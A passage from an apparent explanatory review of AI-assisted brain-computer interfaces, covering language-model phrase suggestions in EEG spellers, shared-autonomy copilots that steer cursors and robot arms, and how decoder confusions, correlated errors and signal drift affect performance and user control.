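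The measure is useful here because a limited vocabulary is the most extreme prior. Strong neural evidence can lead a decoder to output "kefir" even when its language model makes the word unlikely, but not when the word is missing from a fifty-word vocabulary. For simplicity, Jayalath and colleagues assume that users don't attempt words outside the vocabulary. In real use they might, and a decoder that can't decline to respond would output some other word instead.

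However, this measure doesn't separate the brain's contribution from that of the language model, which can raise the amount of information conveyed by guessing well from context. Developers would need to report it alongside a test like the one with random noise, or at least the accuracy with the language model switched off.

### Choosing from suggested phrases

Fusion happens out of sight. Other systems show the language model's guesses on the screen and let the user pick one.

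MindChat (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) is an EEG speller with 40 keys that flicker at different rates. When the user looks at a key, the back of the brain produces a matching rhythm, which the software detects. After each selection, a language model uses the text so far and the conversation history to suggest five words and two sentences. If the user has typed "tell a j", the suggestions include "joke", "jigsaw" and the full sentence "Tell a joke to lighten the mood."

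Ten people using a language model's suggestions needed an average of 13.4 selections per sentence, compared with 35.9 in a simulation of the same tasks without suggestions. Time fell less, from 146 seconds to 98, partly because each round included three seconds for reading the options and another one or two for the model to respond.

ChatBCI-Assist, a P300 speller from Rutgers University, counts a message as successful if it preserves the meaning. *Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji. Naukowcy pokazali potencjał AI* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that ten healthy users averaged 19.7 characters a minute when they had to copy sentences exactly and 30.7 when only the meaning counted. The second figure is nearly three times the speed of ordinary dictionary suggestions. The language model can write most of the message, so the character count grows much faster than the number of choices the user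 makes. As Łysoń points out, this means the system isn't reading the brain three times as fast. Trials with people who have ALS are still being planned.

Someone could object that a user who picks a phrase from a menu isn't saying what they meant, since the machine supplied the words and the user might never have thought of them. An early paper on speech BCIs, *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020), raised a related concern. It identified user control as an especially pressing issue and pointed to the role of language models in decoding.

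Choosing from a menu of suggestions is itself something the user does. People sign greeting cards they didn't write, and mean the words. 张 (2026), in *无需逐字拼写*, stresses that ChatBCI-Assist detects a deliberate choice among options on the screen, and that the user can ignore the suggestions and carry on spelling. A menu may put more of the machine's words in the message than fusion does, but it is better in this respect because the user sees those words before they count as hers.

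But the reply only settles who made the choice, while the objection also concerns what the user had to choose from.

Suppose a woman wants to tell her husband that she is frightened about tomorrow's operation. The menu offers "I'm tired", "I'm in pain" and "I'd like some water". At MindChat's speeds, picking one of these takes about six seconds, while spelling her own sentence without help could take more than two minutes. She picks "I'm tired". She chose it deliberately and the system decoded her choice correctly, but her husband now thinks she is tired, which isn't what she set out to tell him.

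How much a user's choice reveals about their intent depends on the options offered and how hard it is to reject them. Rutgers tuned its language model to the needs of people with ALS, which should speed up requests for water or a different pillow but may help less with joking or arguing.

Existing experiments can't show how often people settle like this. MindChat's users copied sentences that the researchers had chosen, so a suggestion either matched the target or didn't. *ChatBCI* (2024), which describes the predecessor of the Rutgers system, came closer by asking seven people to improvise a sentence from the suggested words, but there is no record of what they would have said without the suggestions. In a better test, users would first choose a message and record it some other way, then write with suggestions, and finally say whether they would accept the result as their own. Healthy volunteers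 could already do this, since they can write the message down beforehand.

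## How AI copilots steer cursors and robot arms

An AI copilot for movement usually acts while the user is still steering, unlike a menu of suggested phrases, which has no effect until the user picks one. The copilot estimates which button or object the user is heading for and nudges the cursor or robot arm toward it many times a second.

Suppose a woman is steering a robot arm over a table that holds a glass and a phone. The software starts by treating the two as equally likely goals. For half a second, the arm moves in a way that is three times as likely if she wants the glass as if she wants the phone, so the software raises the probability that she wants the glass to 75%. Another half-second of similar movement raises it to 90%.

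The copilot then has to turn these probabilities into movement. A review of the field, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, gives the common formula, which in words is:

final command = (1 − m) × user's command + m × copilot's command

Here m is the machine's share, from 0 to 1. It matters most when the copilot is wrong. Say the woman pushes right at 4 cm/s, towards the glass, while the copilot has settled on the phone and pushes up at 4 cm/s:

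| Machine's share m | Velocity right, up (cm/s) | Where the arm goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 0 | Straight to the glass |
| 0.25 | 3, 1 | 18 degrees off course |
| 0.5 | 2, 2 | Halfway between the two |
| 0.9 | 0.4, 3.6 | Almost straight to the phone |

She can see this happening and push back. At m = 0.5, she can stop the upward drift by pushing down as hard as the copilot pushes up. Above that, she can't stop it herself if her commands have the same top speed as the copilot's, and she has to rely on the software to treat her pushing as evidence and change its estimate. Farhadi and colleagues note that higher confidence typically brings more assistance, so a copilot's mistakes are hardest to resist when its confidence is high.

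### Takeover, blending and intervention

Many early systems waited for a trigger and then took over, rather than blending the user's control with the robot's. *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) describes several. In two, the user picked an object on a screen, by gaze or through the brain's response to flashes near it, and could not intervene while the robot did the rest. In another, the user steered an arm until it came near an object, then the robot grasped the object automatically and the user could not abort.

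Downey's team at the University of Pittsburgh instead tried blending the user's commands with the software's, in two people with tetraplegia who had intracortical implants. A camera found the objects on the table, and the software surrounded each stable grasp position with an invisible cone 25 cm long. Outside the cone, the user had full control. Inside it, the software assumed that the user wanted the object, and the user's share of the command fell from 99% at the far end of the cone to about 25% halfway in and 0.1% at the grasp position. The user still had to command the hand to close.

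One participant's success at moving cubes rose from 22% to 78%, and the other's from zero to 46%. The second participant also tried to lift a specific cube from two nearby ones. The researchers told him which cube to lift but did not tell the robot. He succeeded in 92% of 24 trials with blending and 46% without. With blending, he lifted the wrong cube once.

If the software picked the wrong object, the user could override it by steering out of the cone, as the team shows in a video. But going by the formula alone, this override weakens quickly as the hand nears the object. At the grasp position, a user pushing away at 10 cm/s adds only 0.1 mm/s to the hand's velocity, so the only practical option left is not to close the hand.

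EEG systems have used similar methods. *Vision-aided brain–machine interface training system for robotic arm control and clinical application* (2019) describes a robotic arm that a camera-guided system pulled towards one of four targets. Two people with spinal cord injuries trained to use the arm.

Robots can also do most of a task and let the user adjust it. Handelman, Osborn and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding*, had a man with a spinal cord injury cut and eat a pastry with two robot arms, one holding a fork and the other a knife. Positioning both hands takes twelve numbers. At any step, he controlled at most four of them and the robot controlled the rest. This let him choose where to cut and how big a piece to take.

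The robot also had to infer when he was satisfied with each step. It waited for him to start giving input, then treated 1.1 seconds of inactivity as approval to move on. When the team had the settings wrong, steps ended before he had the fork or knife where he wanted it. He got a piece of pastry to his mouth in seven of 37 trials, but the team used most of them for calibration, so this isn't a fair estimate of how reliable a finished system would be.

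A more cautious copilot intervenes only when the user's action is clearly bad. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) compare the estimated outcomes of the user's action and the copilot's for every goal the user might have. The copilot's action replaces the user's only if it is better for all of them. In the game Lunar Lander, for example, firing the main engine while the rocket is tipping over is a mistake wherever the player wants to land, so the copilot can correct it without knowing the landing site.

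Eight people played the game with ordinary controllers, with no brain signals involved:

| Control | Landed at the goal | Landed elsewhere | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player alone | 14.0% | 0.2% | 85.8% | 0% |
| Copilot always on | 68.2% | 14.4% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| Copilot only when better for every goal | 91.7% | 0% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

The always-on copilot was the best at preventing crashes, but a score that counted only crashes would leave out its other failures. In about one game in seven it landed the rocket safely in the wrong place, and in another one in seven the rocket never landed.

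### The UCLA study

In September 2025, Jonathan Kao's laboratory at UCLA, where McMahan also works, published tests of two copilots for an EEG system in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. One helped to move a cursor and the other a robot arm. Three people without impairments and a man paralysed from the waist down completed the study.

The results for paralysis come from one man, whom the researchers chose partly for his EEG signals. They evaluated two other people with spinal cord injuries for a day each but went no further, because the participants' attempted leg movements didn't change the EEG enough to decode. The team notes in the supplement that other movements or mental tasks might have worked for these two, but did not test any. A third person with a spinal cord injury controlled the cursor in pilot sessions but left for personal reasons.

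In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, the 2024 preprint of the study, Lee, Lee and colleagues describe a decoder in which a neural network extracts features from the EEG and a Kalman filter turns them into a velocity. To move the cursor left or right, the man tried to move his left or right leg. Trying to move both moved it up, and keeping still moved it down. The other three participants actually moved their hands and feet, so unlike him, they felt their limbs move.

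To keep the network from relying on eye movements, the team trained it on a task in which the instruction "left leg" could appear at any of eight places on the screen, so the direction of the man's gaze did not indicate which leg he was trying to move. If he attempted the correct movement, the cursor moved towards the words.

Afterwards the researchers tried to recover the target's position from the network's features and succeeded 8.0% of the time, below the 12.5% expected by chance. They also failed to predict eye-tracker readings from them. This is a good check, but the researchers overstate it slightly when they say it proves the features contained no eye movements, since a better method might still find a trace. They also froze the network after training, so later adjustments to the Kalman filter could not bring back eye signals that the network had discarded.

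#### The cursor copilot

In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of eight targets arranged in a circle and stay on it for half a second. With the centre, where each trial began, that made nine possible goals. The copilot never saw the EEG. It received the cursor's position and the decoded velocity, and assigned each of the nine places a "charge" between 0 and 1. The charges attracted the cursor, and the software added up the pulls:

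cursor velocity = 0.6 × decoded velocity + 0.3 × copilot velocity

The copilot's influence varies even though the weights are fixed. If all nine charges are equal and the cursor is in the centre, the pulls cancel out and the user steers alone. As the charge concentrates on one target, the pull towards it grows.

Training a copilot by trial and error takes far more practice than a person can give, so the team trained this one on a simulated user. The simulated user always aimed at the correct target but changed direction 300 to 600 milliseconds late, with angular errors and random jitter. The copilot received a reward whenever the cursor got closer to the target.

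The copilot also helped real people. The paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute with it as without it, and the healthy participants hit 2.1 times as many, according to the published figures in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review. The study's preprint had reported 4.3 and 2.3.

Most of the gain seems to have come at the end of the movement. In the preprint, the time to first touch the target did not fall significantly, but the median time spent settling on it afterwards fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. ReFIT also helped mainly with stopping. Paths became straighter as well, so the copilot did some steering on the way. Once the cursor is touching a target, though, most of the user's intent can be inferred from its position alone. The hit rate is therefore good evidence that the copilot can hold a cursor still, but weaker evidence that it can tell early on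 where someone wants to go.

Lee and colleagues go further and claim that the copilot correctly inferred the goal on every successful trial. They reason that the cursor would otherwise never have reached the correct target. But a trial counted as successful only if the cursor reached the target the researchers had named. Any trial that a wrong inference ruined counted as a failure, so the claim would hold even for a copilot that often inferred the wrong goal.

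A successful trial also doesn't prove that the copilot inferred the right target. The decoded velocity has twice the weight of the copilot's, so a user could sometimes move the cursor to the right target even while the copilot pulled it toward a wrong one. A proper test would record which target had the largest charge at each moment, in both failed and successful trials, and report how often and how early it was the right one. Since the median success rate with the copilot was 100%, wrong inferences can't have made many trials fail, but they could have slowed some down.

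A trial ended only when the cursor was held on the correct target or 24 seconds ran out, so resting on a wrong target only wasted time. On a real screen, it might open a file or send a message. A copilot that is very good at holding the cursor on a target could then trigger an unintended action whenever it picks the wrong one.

#### The arm copilot

The robot-arm copilot worked differently. Participants steered the arm above a table with the same decoded velocity, while a camera and an object-recognition model located coloured blocks and crosses. The arm picked up a block whenever the gripper came within 2.54 cm of it, then put the block down when the gripper came within 2.54 cm of a cross.

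The arm copilot in this system mostly measured a distance, and no part of the system decoded a wish to grasp. UCLA Samueli's announcement, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), nevertheless says that the AI "inferred the users' intent". The copilot belongs with older systems that take over control, rather than with those that blend the user's commands with the AI's. The benefit is that the decoder needs to supply only a direction, and four distinguishable brain states are enough to operate a robot hand.

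In the simpler arm task, participants had to move one named block to one named cross. The paralysed man completed none of 32 trials without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. The healthy participants together completed 25 of 80 without it and 63 of 80 with it. Without the copilot, the arm attempted a grasp only after staying within a 6 cm radius for four seconds, which is hard with a jittery signal. So the comparison mostly measures how much easier it is to move the arm over a block than to hold it there.

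Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, which carries the publisher's press release, says the man improved almost fourfold at tasks such as moving a cursor "or operating a robotic arm". The fourfold figure applies only to the cursor. Without help, he scored zero on the arm task, so his improvement there can't be expressed as a ratio.

In the harder task, four blocks and four crosses were scattered over the table, and the man had to move each block to its matching cross in a set order. He did seven of these sequences, in a median of about six and a half minutes each, and 26 of the 28 blocks (93%) ended on the correct cross. This score covers only the final arrangement, and participants could fix mistakes along the way by putting a block back or moving it again. The supplement lists no sequences without the copilot, so the claim that he could not do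 this task unaided seems to rest on his score of zero in the simpler task.

An arm that grasps any object it comes close to will sometimes grasp the wrong one on its way to the target. The researchers counted every out-of-order block as an error, but the user, the EEG decoder or the distance rule could cause such an error.

In one case, the cause of the copilot's errors is known. For the man's first four sequences, its rule required the gripper to be close to a block or cross, and that object also had to score highest on a formula that took account of the direction he was steering. This rule led the copilot to misread his intent three times. Twice the arm reached a cross but failed to put the block down, and once it failed to pick up the correct block and took a wrong one instead. For the remaining sequences, the copilot used distance alone.

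### When the goal isn't on the list

All these copilots choose from a list of goals, either written by the designers or compiled from camera images. Lee and colleagues say that in free drawing, which has no fixed targets, the system becomes an ordinary BCI.

That's the right behaviour, but the software has to detect when it's needed. The cursor copilot could in principle stop steering by setting all nine charges to zero. Its training didn't encourage this, because the simulated user's target was always one of the nine places. A real user might want to park the cursor in an empty part of the screen to read what is underneath it.

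McMahan and colleagues have the best evidence of how much a copilot can hurt performance, although they used simulated pilots and a different kind of copilot. The pilots used a two-jointed arm to touch targets that could appear anywhere within reach. An expert pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute alone and none with a copilot that was always on. With a copilot that intervened only when its action was better for every goal, the expert still hit 18.8 a minute.

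A copilot can look confident about a goal that explains the user's movement poorly, partly because the probabilities of the goals it considers must add up to 100%. Suppose the woman at the table is reaching for a crumb between the glass and the phone, but the software considers only the glass and the phone as goals. It calculates that her movement has a 2% chance if she wants the glass and a 0.5% chance if she wants the phone. Both goals fit badly, but the glass still gets a probability of 80%.

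One remedy is to add "something else" to the list. If it has a starting probability of 10%, the glass and the phone split the rest, and someone who wants something else would make this movement 10% of the time, then the glass falls to 42% and "something else" leads with 47%. The software now needs more evidence before it commits, so it is slower to help when she does want the glass. Designers have to choose the starting probability, and zero will always perform best in a laboratory task where every trial has a listed target.

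The arm copilot has a stricter version of the same limit. It will put a block down only on a cross or back where the block came from, so the user can't leave it on a bare patch of table. The user also can't nudge a block aside or point at it, because the copilot grasps any block the arm comes close to. These actions are unavailable in the same way as a word missing from a fifty-word vocabulary. The effect of such mismatches over a whole day, including actions the user regrets, depends on how often they happen and how easily the user can undo them.

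### Reading the goal once

A copilot can also go further and do all of the steering. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) converts about a second of activity from a monkey's motor and premotor cortex into a code and passes it to a robot controller. The controller then uses cameras to carry out the whole grasp by itself.

The experiment used old recordings of monkeys reaching and a simulated robot arm, so no user was in the loop. Only the direction of the reach linked the recordings to the arm. Each scene had three cubes, placed in three of seven possible directions. Any of them could be the target, so the controller could not tell from the picture which one it was.

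In 30 test scenes, the arm went to the intended cube every time and lifted it in 27. The team then replaced the recording with one of a reach in another direction and changed nothing else. The arm never lifted the original cube. In 16 scenes the new direction pointed at a different cube, and the arm took that one in 13 of them. This tests what determines the action more cleanly than anything in the UCLA study, and it would be easy to repeat with a copilot and a person.

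Over 132 scenes, the arm completed 107 grasps when the controller received the full neural code and 91 when it received only a label for the decoded direction. The code seems to help because it's a convenient format for the controller to learn from, not because it carries more of what the monkey intended. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced each code with the average for its direction, which removes everything specific to that reach. The controller did just as well, completing 83 of 102 grasps against 80 with the original codes.

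The choice of brain area mattered more. In most trials of one maze experiment, barriers or distractors made the monkey's hand set off in a direction other than that of the final target. Activity from the premotor cortex, which is involved in planning, led to 102 completed grasps out of 132, compared with 70 for activity from the primary motor cortex. On straight reaches, the two areas revealed the goal about equally well. So when an attempted movement differs from its goal, it matters whether the electrodes pick up the movement or the goal.

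The main drawback, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the system reads the user's intent once and keeps it until the attempt ends, which can take more than 20 seconds. If the reading is wrong, the arm smoothly and competently grasps the wrong object. In ordinary BCI control, a decoding error bends only one part of the path, and the user can correct it. The decoder in the main experiment identified the correct direction 90.6% of the time. In another experiment, the team took the reading before the signal to move, and the arm still went to the correct cube in 29 of 30 scenes. Reading intent this early would make a system faster, but people sometimes prepare a movement and then decide against it.

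### Language models as interpreters

Farhadi and colleagues see language models as the next step for shared autonomy, and two projects from 2026 use them to interpret EEG in quite different ways.

*Brain-Language-Action (BLA) Models* (2026) describes a drone controller built for one person. A language model receives a compact summary of the EEG and a written description of what the brain states should mean, then outputs commands for the drone. This is meant to get more commands from the same few distinguishable states. For example, imagining a left-hand movement could mean "turn left" under one description and "land" under another. The project reports high accuracy, but a test on one person is weak evidence of how well the controller would work for others.

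This adds a kind of error that a plain decoder doesn't have. The software can identify the brain state perfectly and still do the wrong thing because the user has lost track of which description is active. Typing a password with caps lock on is a similar mistake, but the consequences can be worse when the user is flying a drone.

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026), a classifier estimates from EEG how satisfied a person is with an image generator's output, and the system uses this estimate, instead of commands, to guide what it generates next. The paper reports that EEG can predict satisfaction and describes the work as a first step.

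Being pleased with a result isn't the same as deciding on it, even though a signal that reacts to the result seems closer to the decision a user endorses than any cursor does. A person can like a picture and not want to send it to anyone. The difference hardly matters with images, because the user can look at the result and discard it, but it would matter a great deal if the same method chose messages or purchases.

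### Who keeps control

Researchers who build copilots have warned for years about users losing control. Farhadi and colleagues say that opaque systems, and systems that often override the user without a clear reason, cause frustration and erode trust. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, cite user studies in which switching control between person and robot weakened people's sense of agency, the experience of having caused an action oneself.

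Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sharing control may reduce the user's autonomy, which can frustrate users and worsen performance, and they expect future copilots to provide more assistance than theirs did. As a solution, they point to the selective method that McMahan and colleagues developed in the same laboratory. The Lunar Lander players preferred this method to the always-on copilot and felt that their own inputs had more effect.

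The method suits people who can already steer reasonably well. McMahan and colleagues prove that it won't make a near-perfect pilot worse, but it may not help BCI users with weak signals enough. In the simulated reaching task, a pilot whose actions were often random went from 1.6 targets a minute to 3.3, still far below the expert's 18.8. A shaky push towards the glass is rarely worse than the alternative for every possible goal, so the copilot rarely intervenes. By contrast, the UCLA cursor copilot helped the paralysed man so much because it acted on a guess about which target he wanted.

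The guarantee of "better for every goal" also covers only the goals that the software considers, so a movement that looks like a mistake for all of those may be right for another. McMahan and colleagues tried to solve this by treating many possible next positions as goals, which worked in simulation. No published study has tested either version with a person using a BCI.

In 2016, Downey and colleagues suggested a simpler approach, which was to let users turn the assistance on and off with a brain signal or a physical switch. The man in the UCLA study could press a switch, since his hands work. Someone with advanced ALS would need a spare brain signal, which the UCLA decoder doesn't provide. It distinguishes four states and uses all of them for steering, including keeping still, which moves the cursor down.

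## How repeated misreadings add up over a task

Copilots update their guess about the user's goal many times during a movement, so one misreading may do little harm if later readings outweigh it. Whether they do depends on which goals the decoder confuses with each other, and an accuracy score doesn't measure that.

Misreadings are most damaging when a task is a chain of separate choices and the machine acts on each one. *NOIR 2.0* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an EEG system for directing a robot arm through household tasks such as wiping up a spill. Each task takes four to six steps, and the decoder correctly identified the one participant's intended skill 61% of the time. If the robot had acted on every reading, it would have completed five steps without a wrong skill only about 8% of the time (0.61⁵). The participant usually succeeded within two attempts because they could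 reject a wrong reading by tensing their jaw.

A machine can also make a poor decoder useful by taking many readings of the same intention before it decides, or by revising its decision as more readings come in. *Improving the Performance of an Auditory Brain-Computer Interface Using Virtual Sound Sources* uses a measure of usefulness that is zero below 50% accuracy, because users would always be correcting errors. That makes sense if every output takes effect, but not if the software combines outputs.

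### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that shows how often a decoder gives each output for each thing the user might intend. Here are two invented decoders for a robot arm, both 60% accurate if the user wants the three objects equally often:

| User wants | Decoder A outputs glass / phone / lamp | Decoder B outputs glass / phone / lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | 60% / 20% / 20% | 50% / 50% / 0% |
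| Phone | 20% / 60% / 20% | 50% / 50% / 0% |
| Lamp | 20% / 20% / 60% | 10% / 10% / 80% |

If the user wants the glass, 50 readings from decoder A will include about 30 for "glass" and 10 for each of the others. The errors are random, so the correct answer's lead grows as readings accumulate. Decoder B produces the same even mixture of "glass" and "phone" whichever of the two the user wants, so the software can't choose between them any better after a thousand readings than after one.

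Real decoders make some errors more often than others. In P300 spellers, wrong selections tend to fall in neighbouring rows and columns, as *Prediction of Auditory and Visual P300 Brain-Computer Interface Aptitude* notes. But measuring how often each error occurs takes a lot of data. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* points out that spellers have so many options that a typical experiment yields only a few examples of each.

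### When regret stops growing

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kim, Ballyk and colleagues, 2026) works out how much these confusions hurt performance over a whole task. It analyses a planner, the software that chooses the robot's next move. At each step, the planner picks the goal that best explains all the decoder outputs so far and moves the robot toward it as if that goal were certain.

Regret is the extra cost a planner accumulates over a task compared with one that knew the goal from the start. In the experiments, the cost at each step is the robot's distance from the correct target.

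How fast the planner can tell two goals apart depends on how much their rows in the confusion matrix overlap. For two goals with mirror-image errors, the overlap is easy to calculate: for each output, multiply its probabilities under the two goals and take the square root, then add the results. Identical rows have an overlap of 1, and rows with no outputs in common have an overlap of 0. The Chernoff information between the goals is the negative logarithm of this overlap. (For lopsided errors, the formula weights the two rows differently, choosing the weights that make the overlap smallest.)

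After t independent readings, the chance of mistaking one goal for the other is at most the overlap to the power t. Adding this up over every step gives a limit on the expected number of steps spent heading for the wrong goal:

expected wrong-goal steps ≤ overlap / (1 − overlap)

Suppose there are only two goals:

- If the decoder reads each correctly 60% of the time, the overlap is 2 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.9798. The bound is 0.9798 / 0.0202, or about 48 steps.
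- At 90%, the overlap is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, and the bound is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 steps.

These limits hold however long the task lasts. They are also higher than the totals from adding up the exact error probabilities, which are 12 wrong steps at 60% and about 0.3 at 90%.

With more goals, Kim and colleagues add up the bounds for all the wrong alternatives to each goal, then average over the goals. They prove that regret stays below a fixed limit if every pair of goals has different rows. If any two rows are identical, regret grows in proportion to task length. The underlying statistics are older, and Li (2015), in *Discriminating quantum states*, notes that in classical statistics, too, the hardest pair to distinguish determines how fast errors disappear.

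Accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a decoder always reads nine of ten goals correctly but always mistakes the tenth for the ninth. Its average accuracy across the goals is 90%, but software that relies on its outputs never identifies the tenth goal. In a 600-step task, the software heads for the wrong place at every step when the user wants the tenth goal. Across all ten goals, that averages to 60 wrong steps per task.

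By comparison, a decoder that is right only half the time but spreads its errors evenly over the other nine goals has a bound of 31.5 wrong steps, however long the task. After 315 steps, it is therefore certain to have the better average.

A fixed limit on the number of wrong-goal steps can still be too high to be useful. Kim and colleagues built five confusion matrices for four goals, all exactly 50% accurate, with one pair of goals harder to distinguish in each successive matrix. Regret over 600 steps rose from 22.7 to 162.6. For the hardest pair, the limit is about 14,000 steps, over twenty times the length of the task.

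### Is the new measure better than accuracy?

Kim and colleagues propose comparing decoders by the bound on wrong-goal steps. Their most striking example comes from one person in a public EEG dataset, who imagined four kinds of movement. Two decoders each got 20 of 57 validation trials right (35.1%), but the bound was 99 steps for the first and 171 for the second. The team then ran a simulated planner with confusion matrices from a later session. Over 600 steps, regret was 11.3 with the first decoder and 108.8 with the second, a 9.6-fold difference.

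However, in that later session the first decoder was 48.3% accurate and the second 34.7%, so the example doesn't show that two equally accurate decoders can differ almost tenfold in regret. The decoders had tied on a test of 57 trials, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The bound did pick the better decoder from those trials, but a random choice would have had a 50% chance of doing so. Kim and colleagues present the case only as an illustration, and the five constructed matrices are better evidence that confusions matter when accuracy is equal.

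The measure tracked regret well when decoders used different kinds of information. Across 17 image classifiers based on features such as colour and texture, it explained 89% of the variation in regret, compared with 70% for accuracy. In pairs of similarly accurate decoders that used different body sensors, such as muscle electrodes and a data glove, it correctly predicted which decoder had more regret about 77% of the time.

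Most of this advantage disappeared when all the decoders used the same signal. In 417 pairs of similarly accurate EEG decoders from 46 people, the measure was correct only 56% of the time and beat chance for only 24 of the 46 people. With muscle signals alone, accuracy was the better predictor across all 440 conditions, although each confusion matrix came from only 35 test trials covering 23 movements. Kim and colleagues explain that, within one type of signal, more accurate decoders also tend to separate the hardest pair better.

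This limits the measure's use for BCIs, because an engineer choosing a decoder for an EEG cap or an implant usually compares decoders of the same signal. The striking example also compared two decoders of the same signal. For now, the confusion matrix seems more useful for finding pairs of goals that a decoder can barely distinguish than for ranking decoders that are otherwise similar.

### What changes in live use

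The proof assumes that the user's goal stays fixed, that errors are independent, and that the machine's actions don't affect the decoder's outputs. These assumptions were built into the simulation, in which no person steered the robot, so the simulated planner could not be used to test them.

#### People change their minds

Suppose the decoder correctly tells a glass from a phone in 60% of readings, and the user has wanted the glass for 100 readings. The glass has about 60 votes and the phone 40. If the user then switches to the phone, the phone gains about 20 votes on the glass per 100 readings, so it takes about another 100 readings to catch up. A more accurate decoder doesn't shorten this delay. At 90%, the phone gains four times as fast, but the glass also starts with a lead four times as large.

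*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) shows that when copilots accumulate evidence about a fixed goal, the effort needed to redirect the machine grows with the effort already spent on the old goal. A change of mind can therefore push regret far above the bound.

One suggestion is to make the software gradually forget old evidence. If the software keeps 95% of the previous total at each step, the switch in the example takes about 14 readings instead of 100. But then the software can never accumulate enough evidence to become certain. With the 60% decoder, it would be wrong on roughly one step in ten for as long as the task lasted, so regret would keep growing even though the goals are distinguishable. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) instead builds changing goals into the copilot's model of the user.

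#### Errors come in runs

A lapse of attention or a burst of noise can spoil several readings in a row. Willett and colleagues allowed for this in their cursor-control simulator by making each decoding error depend on earlier ones.

If every reading from the 60% decoder repeats for five steps, the decoder's confusion matrix stays the same, but the expected number of wrong steps rises from 12 to 60, above the claimed maximum of 48. Errors that come in runs make Kim and colleagues' bounds too optimistic, although they say that correlated evidence would make the bounds "conservative".

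Correlated errors also weaken simpler safeguards, such as requiring several detections in a row. *Control of an Ambulatory Exoskeleton with a Brain–Machine Interface* describes software that checks the EEG every 62.5 milliseconds and triggers a step only after five consecutive windows indicate attempted movement. If each window had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of five in a row would be one in 100,000. But if neighbouring windows share most of their EEG, as sliding windows usually do, one burst of noise can cause false alarms in all five.

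Slow changes in EEG can also inflate a decoder's measured accuracy. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) found that decoders could score highly by associating labels with these changes. A confusion matrix from such a test would make the goals look easier to distinguish than they are.

#### The user reacts to the machine

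This can improve or worsen the result. A user who sees the arm heading for the wrong object may try harder or try something different. That could let the software identify even the tenth goal in the earlier example, since the proof that it never can assumes that the user keeps producing the same outputs. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tries to encourage such corrections by making the robot's movements show clearly which goal it has inferred.

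Feedback can also make the signal worse. *Flaws in current human training protocols for spontaneous Brain-Computer Interfaces* cites an experiment in which continuous feedback helped some EEG users and hindered others. *Exoskeleton-guided passive movement elicits standardized EEG patterns for generalizable BCIs* (2025) reports that moving a person's limb evokes consistent EEG patterns, so an exoskeleton's movement can affect the recording. If the decoder mistakes those patterns for an attempt to move, a wrong movement will look as if the user intended it.

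The best live comparison of decoding accuracy with task performance used muscle signals. *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (Hariri, Englehart and Scheme, 2026) tested 16 able-bodied people who steered a cursor with hand and wrist gestures. On recorded gestures, the most accurate controller fitted to each user's own data was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the best one trained only on other people. In live use, people reached 67.2% of the targets with the first controller and 71.0% with the second, not a significant difference. The second also gave straighter, steadier paths. People may be less able to compensate for misreadings of brain signals, so the result may not carry over fully to BCIs.

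#### The confusion matrix changes too

The bound relies on a confusion matrix measured beforehand. In the first version of NOIR, the accuracy of skill selection fell from 58% during calibration to 42% during the tasks. In Kim and colleagues' largest EEG dataset, regret exceeded the bound in 14% of 1,594 conditions. They attribute this to small samples, but changes in the signal between sessions could also have contributed.

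### Equal regret, unequal harm

Measuring regret as distance makes all detours of the same length count as equally bad. An arm that spends 12 steps drifting towards the phone instead of the glass wastes a moment. If it drifts the same distance towards a pan of hot oil, the regret is the same, but it could injure someone. Later readings also can't undo an action that has already taken effect, such as sending a message, so a low limit on wrong steps doesn't prevent harm caused by the first one.

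Designers can account for this by penalizing some errors more heavily than others. Hariri and colleagues trained one of their controllers to treat moving when the user was at rest as four times as bad as failing to move. The exoskeleton's controller ignored any trigger outside the movement period, since an unexpected step could make the patient fall. *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a review, recommends judging such exoskeletons by their false-trigger rate and delay as well as their accuracy.

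*A Bayesian dynamic stopping method for evoked response brain-computer interfacing* (Ahmadi, Desain and Thielen, 2024) describes a way to decide when to stop collecting EEG based partly on how serious each type of error is. For an emergency alarm, missing a real call is the worst error, whereas more mistakes are acceptable in a speller in return for speed because users can correct them.

In this method, a speller with 36 equally likely keys needs evidence favoring a key by 35 to 1 before selecting it, if a wrong selection is as bad as a missed one. If a wrong selection is ten times as bad, the speller needs 350 to 1, so the user waits longer. Someone has to decide how much worse a wrong selection is than a missed one, and for a robot arm that depends on what it is about to pick up.

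## How neural signals drift and how decoders are recalibrated

Each error rate so far describes a decoder at the time it was measured. As the relation between neural activity and intent drifts, a fixed decoder gets worse, sometimes within an hour. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, the researchers fitted a decoder for several finger movements, froze it, and tested it until the participant could no longer complete trials reliably. That took 20 minutes on one day and 53 minutes on another. On the first day they then refitted the decoder, which restored control.

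### Where drift comes from

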